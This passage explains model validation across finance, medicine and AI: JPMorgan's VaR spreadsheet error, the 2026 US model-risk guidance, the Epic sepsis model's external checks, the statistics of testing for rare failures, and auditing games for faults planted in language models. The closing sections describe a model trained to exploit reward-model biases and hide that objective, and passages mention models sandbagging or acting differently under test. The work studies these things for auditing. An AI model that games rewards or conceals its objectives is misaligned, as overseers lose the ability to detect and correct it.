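| Move in the rate | Difference | Divided by the average (intended) | Divided by the sum (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | +10 | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 110 to 99 | −11 | −10.5% | −5.3% |
| 99 to 108 | +9 | +8.7% | +4.3% |
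| 108 to 100 | −8 | −7.7% | −3.8% |

The standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility, is 9.2% with the intended formula and 4.6% with the one actually used. If a portfolio loses $1 million for every 1% the rate rises, and the changes follow a normal distribution, its VaR is 1.645 standard deviations, or $15.1 million with the intended formula and $7.5 million with the one used.

A checker who read the formula and knew its purpose could have corrected the error in seconds, as could anyone who entered 100 and 110 and expected 9.5%. But the task force could not establish when the error had entered the spreadsheets. It also found that people had changed formulas and code often and with too few controls, so the error may not have been there when the Model Review Group did its work. In that case, even a perfect review before first use would have missed it, and the bank would have needed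 the independent review of every change that the OCC had recommended in 2000.

Outcomes analysis could have revealed the problem without anyone reading a formula. If VaR is correct, losses should exceed it on about 5% of days. If it is half the correct figure and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed it on about 20% of days. Over 264 days, that means roughly 13 exceedances in the first case and 54 in the second, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Even 40 days would usually be enough, with two exceedances expected in the first case and eight in the second. With only 20 days, the expected numbers are one and four, and chance can easily hide the difference.

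A back-test like this doesn't show whether the theory is wrong, the input data is stale or a formula is mistaken. Some of JPMorgan's instruments traded so rarely that the model received the same price for several days in a row, and this also made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

### How much of the loss the error explains

The new model halved VaR, but the task force did not attribute the whole drop to the wrong formula. It concluded that the error probably halved volatility and lowered VaR, but it could not say how much VaR fell as a result. It did not know whether the error affected every instrument, and the effect on correlations would have offset some of the reduction. The new model also used a different method, which its sponsor expected to produce lower figures, and the stale prices lowered the figure further.

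The bank's own restatement gives the best measure of the total effect. JPMorgan had reported an average VaR of $67 million for the Chief Investment Office in the first quarter of 2012. In May it restated the figure as $129 million, using the old model. The new model had therefore lowered reported VaR by $62 million, but how much of that was due to the formula is unknown.

The trading loss was about $6.2 billion, almost fifty times the restated figure. On 10 April alone, according to the Senate subcommittee, the office lost about $400 million, more than three times even the old model's figure. VaR marks the point beyond which losses should be rare, but it does not measure how large those losses may be. It also covers a single day, too short a time to sell positions of this size. The OCC had noted in 2000 that decision makers often mistake such an estimate for the worst case.

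The traders' decisions caused the loss. The task force blamed a misguided plan to reduce risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, and a series of management failures, according to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*. The traders kept adding positions that they hoped would offset their existing ones. The subcommittee calculated that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. It also found that the traders had put overly favourable values on their positions to hide losses, which no check of the VaR spreadsheet would have revealed.

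There is good reason to doubt that a correct VaR would have stopped the trades. The office would have remained over its limit, and somebody might have asked why. But when the old model showed a breach in January, senior managers raised the limit. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits in the first four months of the year. In February another of the bank's risk measures showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, and a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

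The supervisors didn't intervene in time either. The bank told the OCC in January that a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%, and the subcommittee found that the agency asked no questions. The subcommittee recommended that banks report any new model that materially lowers their measured risk and that regulators investigate it for signs of manipulation. This would make a large and convenient fall in a risk figure a reason to revalidate the model, along with a fixed date or a change to the file. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators over the affair.

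JPMorgan had the model independently validated before first use, and the reviewers identified the manual spreadsheets as a weakness. In SR 11-7's terms, they seem to have had enough competence but too little influence. They attached a condition to their approval that they could not enforce, and they were reviewing a model that the bank needed within days. The case suggests that a bank can go through the validation procedure and still get little from it. It is only weak evidence against validation itself, because much of what SR 11-7 called for did not happen.

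### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter version, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. The FDIC had adopted SR 11-7 in 2017. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and software that follows fixed rules without any such theory.

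JPMorgan's VaR model would still be covered, even though it ran in a spreadsheet, because it rested on statistical theory. The pharmacy's monthly total, in the earlier example, would not be. Cases between these two are open to argument. The step that went wrong at JPMorgan was a subtraction followed by a division, and a bank that kept such steps in a separate file might classify that file as simple arithmetic. That would be a poor reading of the guidance, since the file would be part of the model, but validators may find it harder to insist on seeing the file.

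The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. It still covers other AI models, as the consultancy Patomak explains in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications should therefore validate it under the guidance. If the bank also uses a language model to summarise the applicants' files for the loan officer, the guidance doesn't apply to the summaries, although a bad summary could affect the decision as much as a bad score.

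Validation still has its three parts, but Orrick lists much that the agencies dropped. The new text doesn't discuss in detail back-testing VaR or verifying computer code, the two checks most likely to have exposed JPMorgan's error. It also puts less weight on independence, judging a validation by how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure", though reviewers must still be independent enough to challenge a model objectively. JPMorgan's experience gives some support to this change, since its reviewers had a separate place in the organisation and their review still wasn't rigorous. But the traders also put pressure on them, which is an argument for protecting reviewers better.

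The guidance is also not enforceable. The OCC says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Orrick notes that the agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion.

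The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that accompanied the new text, cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback, and advances in modelling as the reasons for the revision. The industry had complained that examiners and banks had come to treat SR 11-7 as a list of requirements, especially at small banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. The agencies gave one reason for their treatment of generative and agentic AI, which was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

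The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes that reason to mean that no fixed framework could keep up with the technology, and argues that banks still have to govern how they use it. This is partly right, because SR 11-7 was written for models with a documented theory that a validator could assess, and nobody can assess a language model's weights in that way. But outcomes analysis needs no such theory. A bank can compare a sample of an assistant's answers with the correct ones without understanding how the assistant produced them, and frequent changes to a model are a reason to do so more often.

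Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing their use, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI and who challenges the results, and the bank now has to guess which answers will satisfy them. The article raises particular concern about networks of AI agents. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a validator, but when one agent's output becomes the next one's input, errors pass along and nobody may be responsible for the whole. If five agents work in sequence, each is right 99% of the time and none catches another's mistakes, the final result is right only about 95% of the time. Validating each agent separately would not show this, so somebody would also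 have to test the whole chain.

The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, "in the near future." It would cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. By early December 2026, almost eight months later, there was no sign that they had issued it.

Supervisors have begun to cover AI in bank examinations. By June examiners were asking about it during routine visits, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relied on a Reuters report. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group of state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. That month, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating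 AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. By October regulators were stepping up their efforts, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

The OCC has also written a framework for its examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agentic systems. It covers uses from credit decisions and payments to fraud detection and customer service, and has sections on testing, performance monitoring, extensions to model risk management, and internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). Examiners are thus to evaluate much of what the April guidance left out. Leaving these matters to examiners may suit a fast-changing technology better than a fixed rule would. But the April promise that non-compliance will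 bring no criticism protects a bank less if an examiner can raise the same subject under another heading.

### Two supervisors that kept a wider scope

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) is much stricter about spreadsheets. The *Spreadsheet Implementation* clause in its standards for banks' models states that institutions should preferably not run important models in spreadsheets. If they have no alternative at first, the file must meet a quality standard much like the energy company's, with short, traceable formulas, inputs grouped in one place and clear labels. A model that does not meet this standard "must not be employed for regular production".

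Banks must also keep any spreadsheet in regular use under version control, have a second person check it under a documented procedure, and include it in their independent validation. The required consistency checks include entering inputs with known results and testing whether outputs change as expected when inputs change. Either check could have caught a formula that turned a 9.5% change into 4.8%, if someone had applied it to that step and repeated it after each change to the file. The text of the rule does not show how well banks follow it, and JPMorgan's reviewers also had sensible requirements on paper.

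In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, makes independent validation one of five principles for managing model risk. It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The authority defines a model broadly and asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based calculations that materially affect decisions, even if they don't count as models. The statement doesn't exempt generative AI, so a bank whose language model meets the definition has to work out for itself how to validate it.

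## A hospital sepsis model and what testing by sample can show

Hospitals can readily do outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, because they keep detailed records of nearly every patient. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan used such records to check a program that hundreds of American hospitals relied on to predict sepsis, and found that it did much worse than its developer had reported. They could show this because the program failed often. The same method takes far more tests for a system that fails once in 10,000 uses, or once in a million, and if failures are rare enough, nobody can run enough tests.

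### The check at Michigan

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so doctors often can't tell who is developing it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record software used by more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Several times an hour, the model uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a level the hospital has chosen.

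The researchers took 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's alert level, a score of 6, the counts work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model did better than chance, catching 33% of the cases when picking the same number of stays at random would have caught 18%. But doctors had already noticed most of the patients it caught. Among patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

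The area under the curve (AUC) measures accuracy independently of the alert level. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a useless model gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The researchers got 0.63, while Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's alert level suited a team that wants to assess many patients. A higher level would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, without changing the AUC.

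Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides disagreed about what the model should predict, which is a validation question in Grossman and Özlük's sense.

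Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the effect of timing in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
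| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all the stays, so a patient flagged at the earliest stage was no more likely to have it than anyone else. The last row may slightly understate the model's performance, because Kamran and colleagues counted any order for a lactate test as a sign of suspicion, and doctors order that test for other reasons. Even so, a hospital that saw only the 0.87 would have greatly overestimated how much warning the model gave.

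### What happened to the model

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The paper may have had little to do with Epic's decision to replace the model. The new version combines many small decision trees and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients.

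Meanwhile, others also tested the old version. A study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it also predicted sepsis poorly in two county emergency departments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three of the validations, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and finds an AUC of 0.65, so the Michigan result was not due to chance.

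Many hospitals kept the old version anyway. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan paper, over 100 healthcare organisations were still using it and 95 had the new one, according to Epic figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The Michigan validation was independent and its result was clear, but hospitals don't have to change their software because of a journal article.

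The new version is better. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. There were still many false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could get very different results.

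A model's measured performance also depends on how validators count its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays. When they used one score per stay, as most validators do, the AUC was 0.86. But this method takes the highest score shortly before sepsis begins, and nobody can identify that score in advance. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, as a doctor would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

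Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before relying on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that from March to August 2024 the computer stored a score for every patient every 15 minutes without showing the scores to doctors. This is close to what the energy company required of its spreadsheets, except that the hospital group had partly built what it was checking, because it had retrained the model on its own patients.

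### Why the validators didn't need the formula

The old model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk. It was simple enough to read, and Epic said its customers' administrators could see the full formula. A careful reader might have noticed that antibiotics were among the inputs and wondered whether the model was relying on doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. But nobody could tell from the formula how many sepsis cases the model would miss without comparing its scores with which patients developed sepsis.

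The failure was easy to detect because it was so common. If a model catches 33 of 100 sepsis patients, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so 100 cases are enough to show that it misses most of them. Michigan had 100 sepsis cases in about every 1,500 stays, which is less than two weeks of admissions. A short silent trial would have exposed the problem at almost any large hospital.

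The records also showed, at least by the time a patient went home, whether the patient had developed sepsis. Software could label all 38,455 stays from the recorded test results, diagnoses and treatments, so nobody had to reassess them by hand. Hospitals can count a more complex model's failures too, even if those failures are harder to explain. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente warned in an editorial on the Michigan study that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models locally, but several hospital groups have validated Epic's newer, more complex model in the same way.

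### What a clean test shows

A system that rarely fails is a different problem. Suppose a checker runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the system fails with probability p on each test, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker can reasonably reject any p so high that a clean run would have happened less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that the checker can't reject is the solution of

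(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators apply it to side effects that nobody in a trial has had, and medical writers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The value 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the checker had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

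The hospital dose assistant from the earlier example shows what this costs. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, the work adds up as follows:

| Answers checked, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 hours |

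The wards already request 30,000 answers from the model every three days, so nearly all the work of testing it is in finding out whether those answers are right.

A good system may also fail such a test. If the assistant's true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate allowed, the chance of 30,000 correct answers in a row is only 22%. One wrong answer raises the number of answers needed to about 47,000. A developer who corrects the fault and starts counting again needs another 30,000 correct answers, because the earlier ones came from a different system.

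The test sets that AI evaluators commonly use are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to red-team tests, in which evaluators send a model requests designed to draw out harmful answers. AdvBench, a public set, has 520 requests, so a clean result gives an upper bound of one in 174. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 requests would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests. The largest set reviewed had 2,100 requests, enough for a bound of one in 701.

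Even a large test will probably miss a very rare failure. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding the failure (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If people use the model 100 million times a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day. Users give the model far more inputs than the developer could test, but nobody records the failures unless somebody examines the conversations.

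### Telling two versions apart

Revalidation often asks whether a new version of a system is worse than the old one. The number of trials needed depends mainly on how small a difference the checker wants to detect. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of trials per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the checker an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. For failure rates of 1% and 1.5%, the formula gives about 7,700 trials per version. The checker would expect 77 failures from one version and 116 from the other. With 500 trials each, the checker would expect five failures from one and seven or eight from the other, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

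Small changes take many trials to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 1.25% rate takes about 28,000 trials per version. A rise from 1 to 1.5 failures in 10,000 is proportionally as large as a rise from 1% to 1.5%, but detecting it takes about 785,000 trials per version. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce these numbers, because the checker only has to study the questions on which they differ.

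An update can make a rare failure 50% more common without any practical test revealing it. A checker who finds "no significant difference" after a few hundred questions has ruled out only a large deterioration. Updated spreadsheets are easier to check because a program can compare the two versions and list every formula that changed.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these numbers are valid only if the test inputs resemble real use. The sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals because their patients differed, so a bound established in one hospital may not hold in another. Similarly, a bound based on red-team requests can be much too high for ordinary users, who rarely ask for anything harmful, and too low for a determined attacker, who may be more inventive than the test's author. Tests also represent real use poorly if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves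 differently.

The trials must be independent too. Suppose a checker runs 30,000 trials by asking 300 questions 100 times each, and the model always fails on one kind of question that makes up 1 in 10,000 real requests. There is only a 3% chance that the 300 questions include one of that kind, however often the checker repeats them. So 30,000 correct answers would provide little more evidence about this fault than 300 would.

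Asking each question once has the opposite weakness, because the answer to the same question can be safe one time and harmful the next. A request that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time will pass three attempts in a row 86% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in every model tested when each request was repeated many times. About 5.5% of answers still failed when the random selection of word fragments was switched off. A good test therefore needs many different questions, each asked repeatedly.

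Published results often leave unclear what counted as one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares reports of zero or nearly zero failures from several developers. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30. Dividing three by any of these counts would not give a comparable failure rate. A "0%" with no trial count is worse, because it may be rounded and the reader can't calculate a bound from it. The paper compares only one selected result per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

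The test also depends on someone recognising the failures. If the pharmacist overlooks half of the wrong doses, 30,000 apparently clean answers support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 2 in 10,000. If the pharmacist wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000, the test produces about 30 false alarms, ten times as many as the real failures it would find at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Rechecking the rejected answers can clear up most of the false alarms, but it can't find the failures the pharmacist overlooked, because nobody rechecks answers that seemed fine.

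There may be more than one accepted definition of the correct answer, and the choice can change a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues judged one set of scores from 198,494 hospital visits by three accepted definitions of sepsis. The first definition gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, the second 3,881 cases and 0.85, and the third 2,366 cases and 0.94. A developer who is allowed to choose the definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the highest AUC.

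A model in use can also change the records used to validate it. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, so the effect was probably small there. Still, later checks can't fully separate a model's predictions from its effects, which is a good reason to run it silently first, as Mass General Brigham did.

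### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers met this limit long before language models. Some safety-critical software had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than 300 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods couldn't establish such rates.

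Butler and Finelli also considered whether separate teams could solve this problem by writing several versions of a program that check each other. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail in the same run only once in 100 million. They objected that nobody can show the failures are independent without an equally impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to the OCC's advice in 2000 to have two people build the same spreadsheet.

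Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also pointed out, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that building very reliable software is often easier than demonstrating that it is reliable. If a tester starts out thinking every failure rate is equally likely, n trials without a failure give only about a 50% chance that the next n will also be free of failures. To be fairly confident of getting through a day of 100 million uses without a failure, this tester would first have to see many such days.

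The limit has held, and safety engineers have partly learned to work around it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. The tests can support a modest claim about reliability, and a stronger claim needs other evidence. For conventional software, that evidence can include a code review. A language model's weights mostly can't be reviewed in this way, although researchers are trying to find faults by looking inside models.

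Testers can find failures with fewer questions if they know where failures are likely. Suppose all the dose assistant's errors concern newborns, who account for 1% of questions, and it gets one in 100 of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then one in 10,000, but a tester who asks only about newborns will find about one error per 100 questions. The tester can multiply the newborn error rate by 1% to get the overall rate. This is the idea behind importance sampling, in which the tester tries risky inputs more often than they occur in use and then gives them less weight in the estimate. The estimate will be too low if the assistant also makes unsuspected errors about adults.

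*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to look for failure rates as low as one in 100,000 on school mathematics problems whose numbers can be varied. On one problem, a small open model from OpenAI failed 0.025% of the time and a specialised mathematics model 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss. With zero failures in an evaluation of one million, the upper bound on the failure rate was about one in 190,000. A computer can grade these problems by working out the right answers, but few questions about a patient's treatment can be graded so easily. A low failure rate on variations of one problem is also weak evidence about other problems.

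Another approach is to extrapolate from the near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) starts from a question's elicitation probability, the chance that the question will produce the unwanted answer. An ordinary test records only whether that answer appeared. But a language model computes a probability for every fragment of text, and a tester who can see those probabilities can multiply them to find out how likely a particular answer is, without waiting for it to appear. If an answer has 30 fragments and each has a 50% chance, the whole answer has a chance of about one in a billion.

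The most dangerous question in a set of 1,000 is usually more likely to produce a harmful answer than the most dangerous in a set of 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that this highest probability rises in a regular way with the number of questions, so a tester can extend the curve from a small test to a much larger number of uses. This works only if the test questions resemble the later ones and include some from the dangerous extreme. The paper suggests taking questions from past use, or tracking the highest probability while people use the model and updating the forecast, which amounts to continuous revalidation.

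A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates how likely it is that at least one new question will be riskier than a chosen level. If 99.99% of questions have at most a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that 10,000 new questions include a riskier one is 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The researchers tested the method on 7,725 questions, using 30% to make the forecast and the other 70% to check it. They found that the method could model the risk of questions it had not used. But all 7,725 were paraphrases of the same 309 questions, and the forecast covered little more than twice as many questions as it was based on. A developer would have to forecast for thousands of times as many questions as it had tested, including kinds that nobody had thought to test.

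### What a system can do if someone tries harder

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system fails in a stated kind of use, but not on what the system can do when someone uses it in another way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish only lower bounds on capabilities. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can evidently do so. But if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and they have no reliable way of telling whether it could have done better.

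Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. When another team gave the model better tools and a better procedure for working through the problem, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Using a larger sample in the first test would only have made the 5% figure more precise.

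Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is generally pessimistic about AI safety, but they accept that tests can in principle rule out some misuse by people. The testers would have to be better than any attacker at getting the model to do dangerous work. They might manage this with advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further. But these advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

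They are more doubtful about a model that acts on its own, which might deliberately do badly in a test or use abilities that its testers never discovered. They also question a common plan in developers' safety policies, which is to test each model for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. The plan assumes that these warning signs come first and that the next test happens before the dangerous abilities appear. Testing at fixed intervals gives no protection if a model improves faster than expected between tests.

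*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is more optimistic about clean results, pointing out that the upper bound is informative even when it is too high to certify a model as safe. The two positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. A hospital can put an upper bound on how often its assistant gives nurses a wrong dose, but the bound holds only while the model, its instructions and the kinds of questions stay the same. The GPT-4 Turbo result suggests that the difference can be very large when the model has different instructions and new tools. Failed attempts by skilled testers with good tools and plenty of time are still some evidence that an ability is absent, and much stronger evidence than one failed attempt with a standard set-up.

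## Planted faults in language models and the teams that looked for them

AI researchers test auditors much as Panko and others tested spreadsheet inspectors. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a language model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. The results vary far more than those for spreadsheets. In one game, three of four teams worked out exactly what was wrong with a model. In another, a team spent 160 person-hours on five models and did worse than a coin toss would have.

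### One hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues designed the game that most later ones follow and described it in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The game builds on a weakness in how developers train assistants. A reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement, scores the assistant's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the reward model has a bias, the assistant may learn to exploit it instead of helping the user.

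The researchers invented 52 such biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents that presented all 52 biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents. These behaviours were connected only by the claim that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high scores. At first the model readily disclosed this objective, so they also trained it not to.

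Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. Three teams gave the right cause and identified the 52 biases. Each made its breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. The team could then read the list there or question the model about the subject. One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes.

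The fourth team, which failed, had neither the training data nor the model's weights. It could only query the model from outside, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Anthropic considers the data to have been crucial, and the other teams' accounts support this, but the game alone can't show whether the fourth team needed the data or the weights more. The fault in this game could be traced to a fairly specific place in the training data, rather than in the model. Anthropic warns that a real fault may have no small set of documents that explains it.

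### How auditors look for a fault

In the simplest method, an auditor sends the model many different requests, notes anything odd, and varies the request to learn when the oddity appears. One sushi recipe included chocolate, with the explanation that it added depth of flavour. Auditors who control the raw text that the model continues can also write the first words of its answer, or have it generate the user's side of the conversation. In the game, both techniques sometimes produced text about reward models that direct questions didn't produce.

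Talking to a model counts as testing rather than reviewing in Pryor's sense, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of expected answers to check the replies against. A model's explanation of its behaviour is also just another output and may be wrong, whereas a spreadsheet formula is the actual calculation.

A second method is to search the training data. In a semantic search, software turns the auditor's query and each document into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. A query about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours found the documents about the biases, but a query using the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. The auditor therefore has to partly suspect the cause already. Reading training data is more like reading the notes a spreadsheet's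 builder worked from than reading the formulas, so the auditor still has to check what the model learned from the data.

Interpretability tools are the closest equivalent to opening a spreadsheet file and inspecting its contents. Each layer of a language model computes a large set of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations from a few "features" drawn from a very large set. They label a feature based on the texts in which it is most active. To investigate an odd answer, an auditor lists the features that were active while the model wrote it and looks for any that don't belong.

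While the model was writing its chocolate recipes, features about reward-model biases were active alongside features about cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is a little like changing a cell in a spreadsheet and recalculating. But a formula states the whole calculation exactly, while a feature's label is somebody's interpretation of one part of it. Auditors also see only the features that are active on the inputs they try, whereas they can read a formula without running it.

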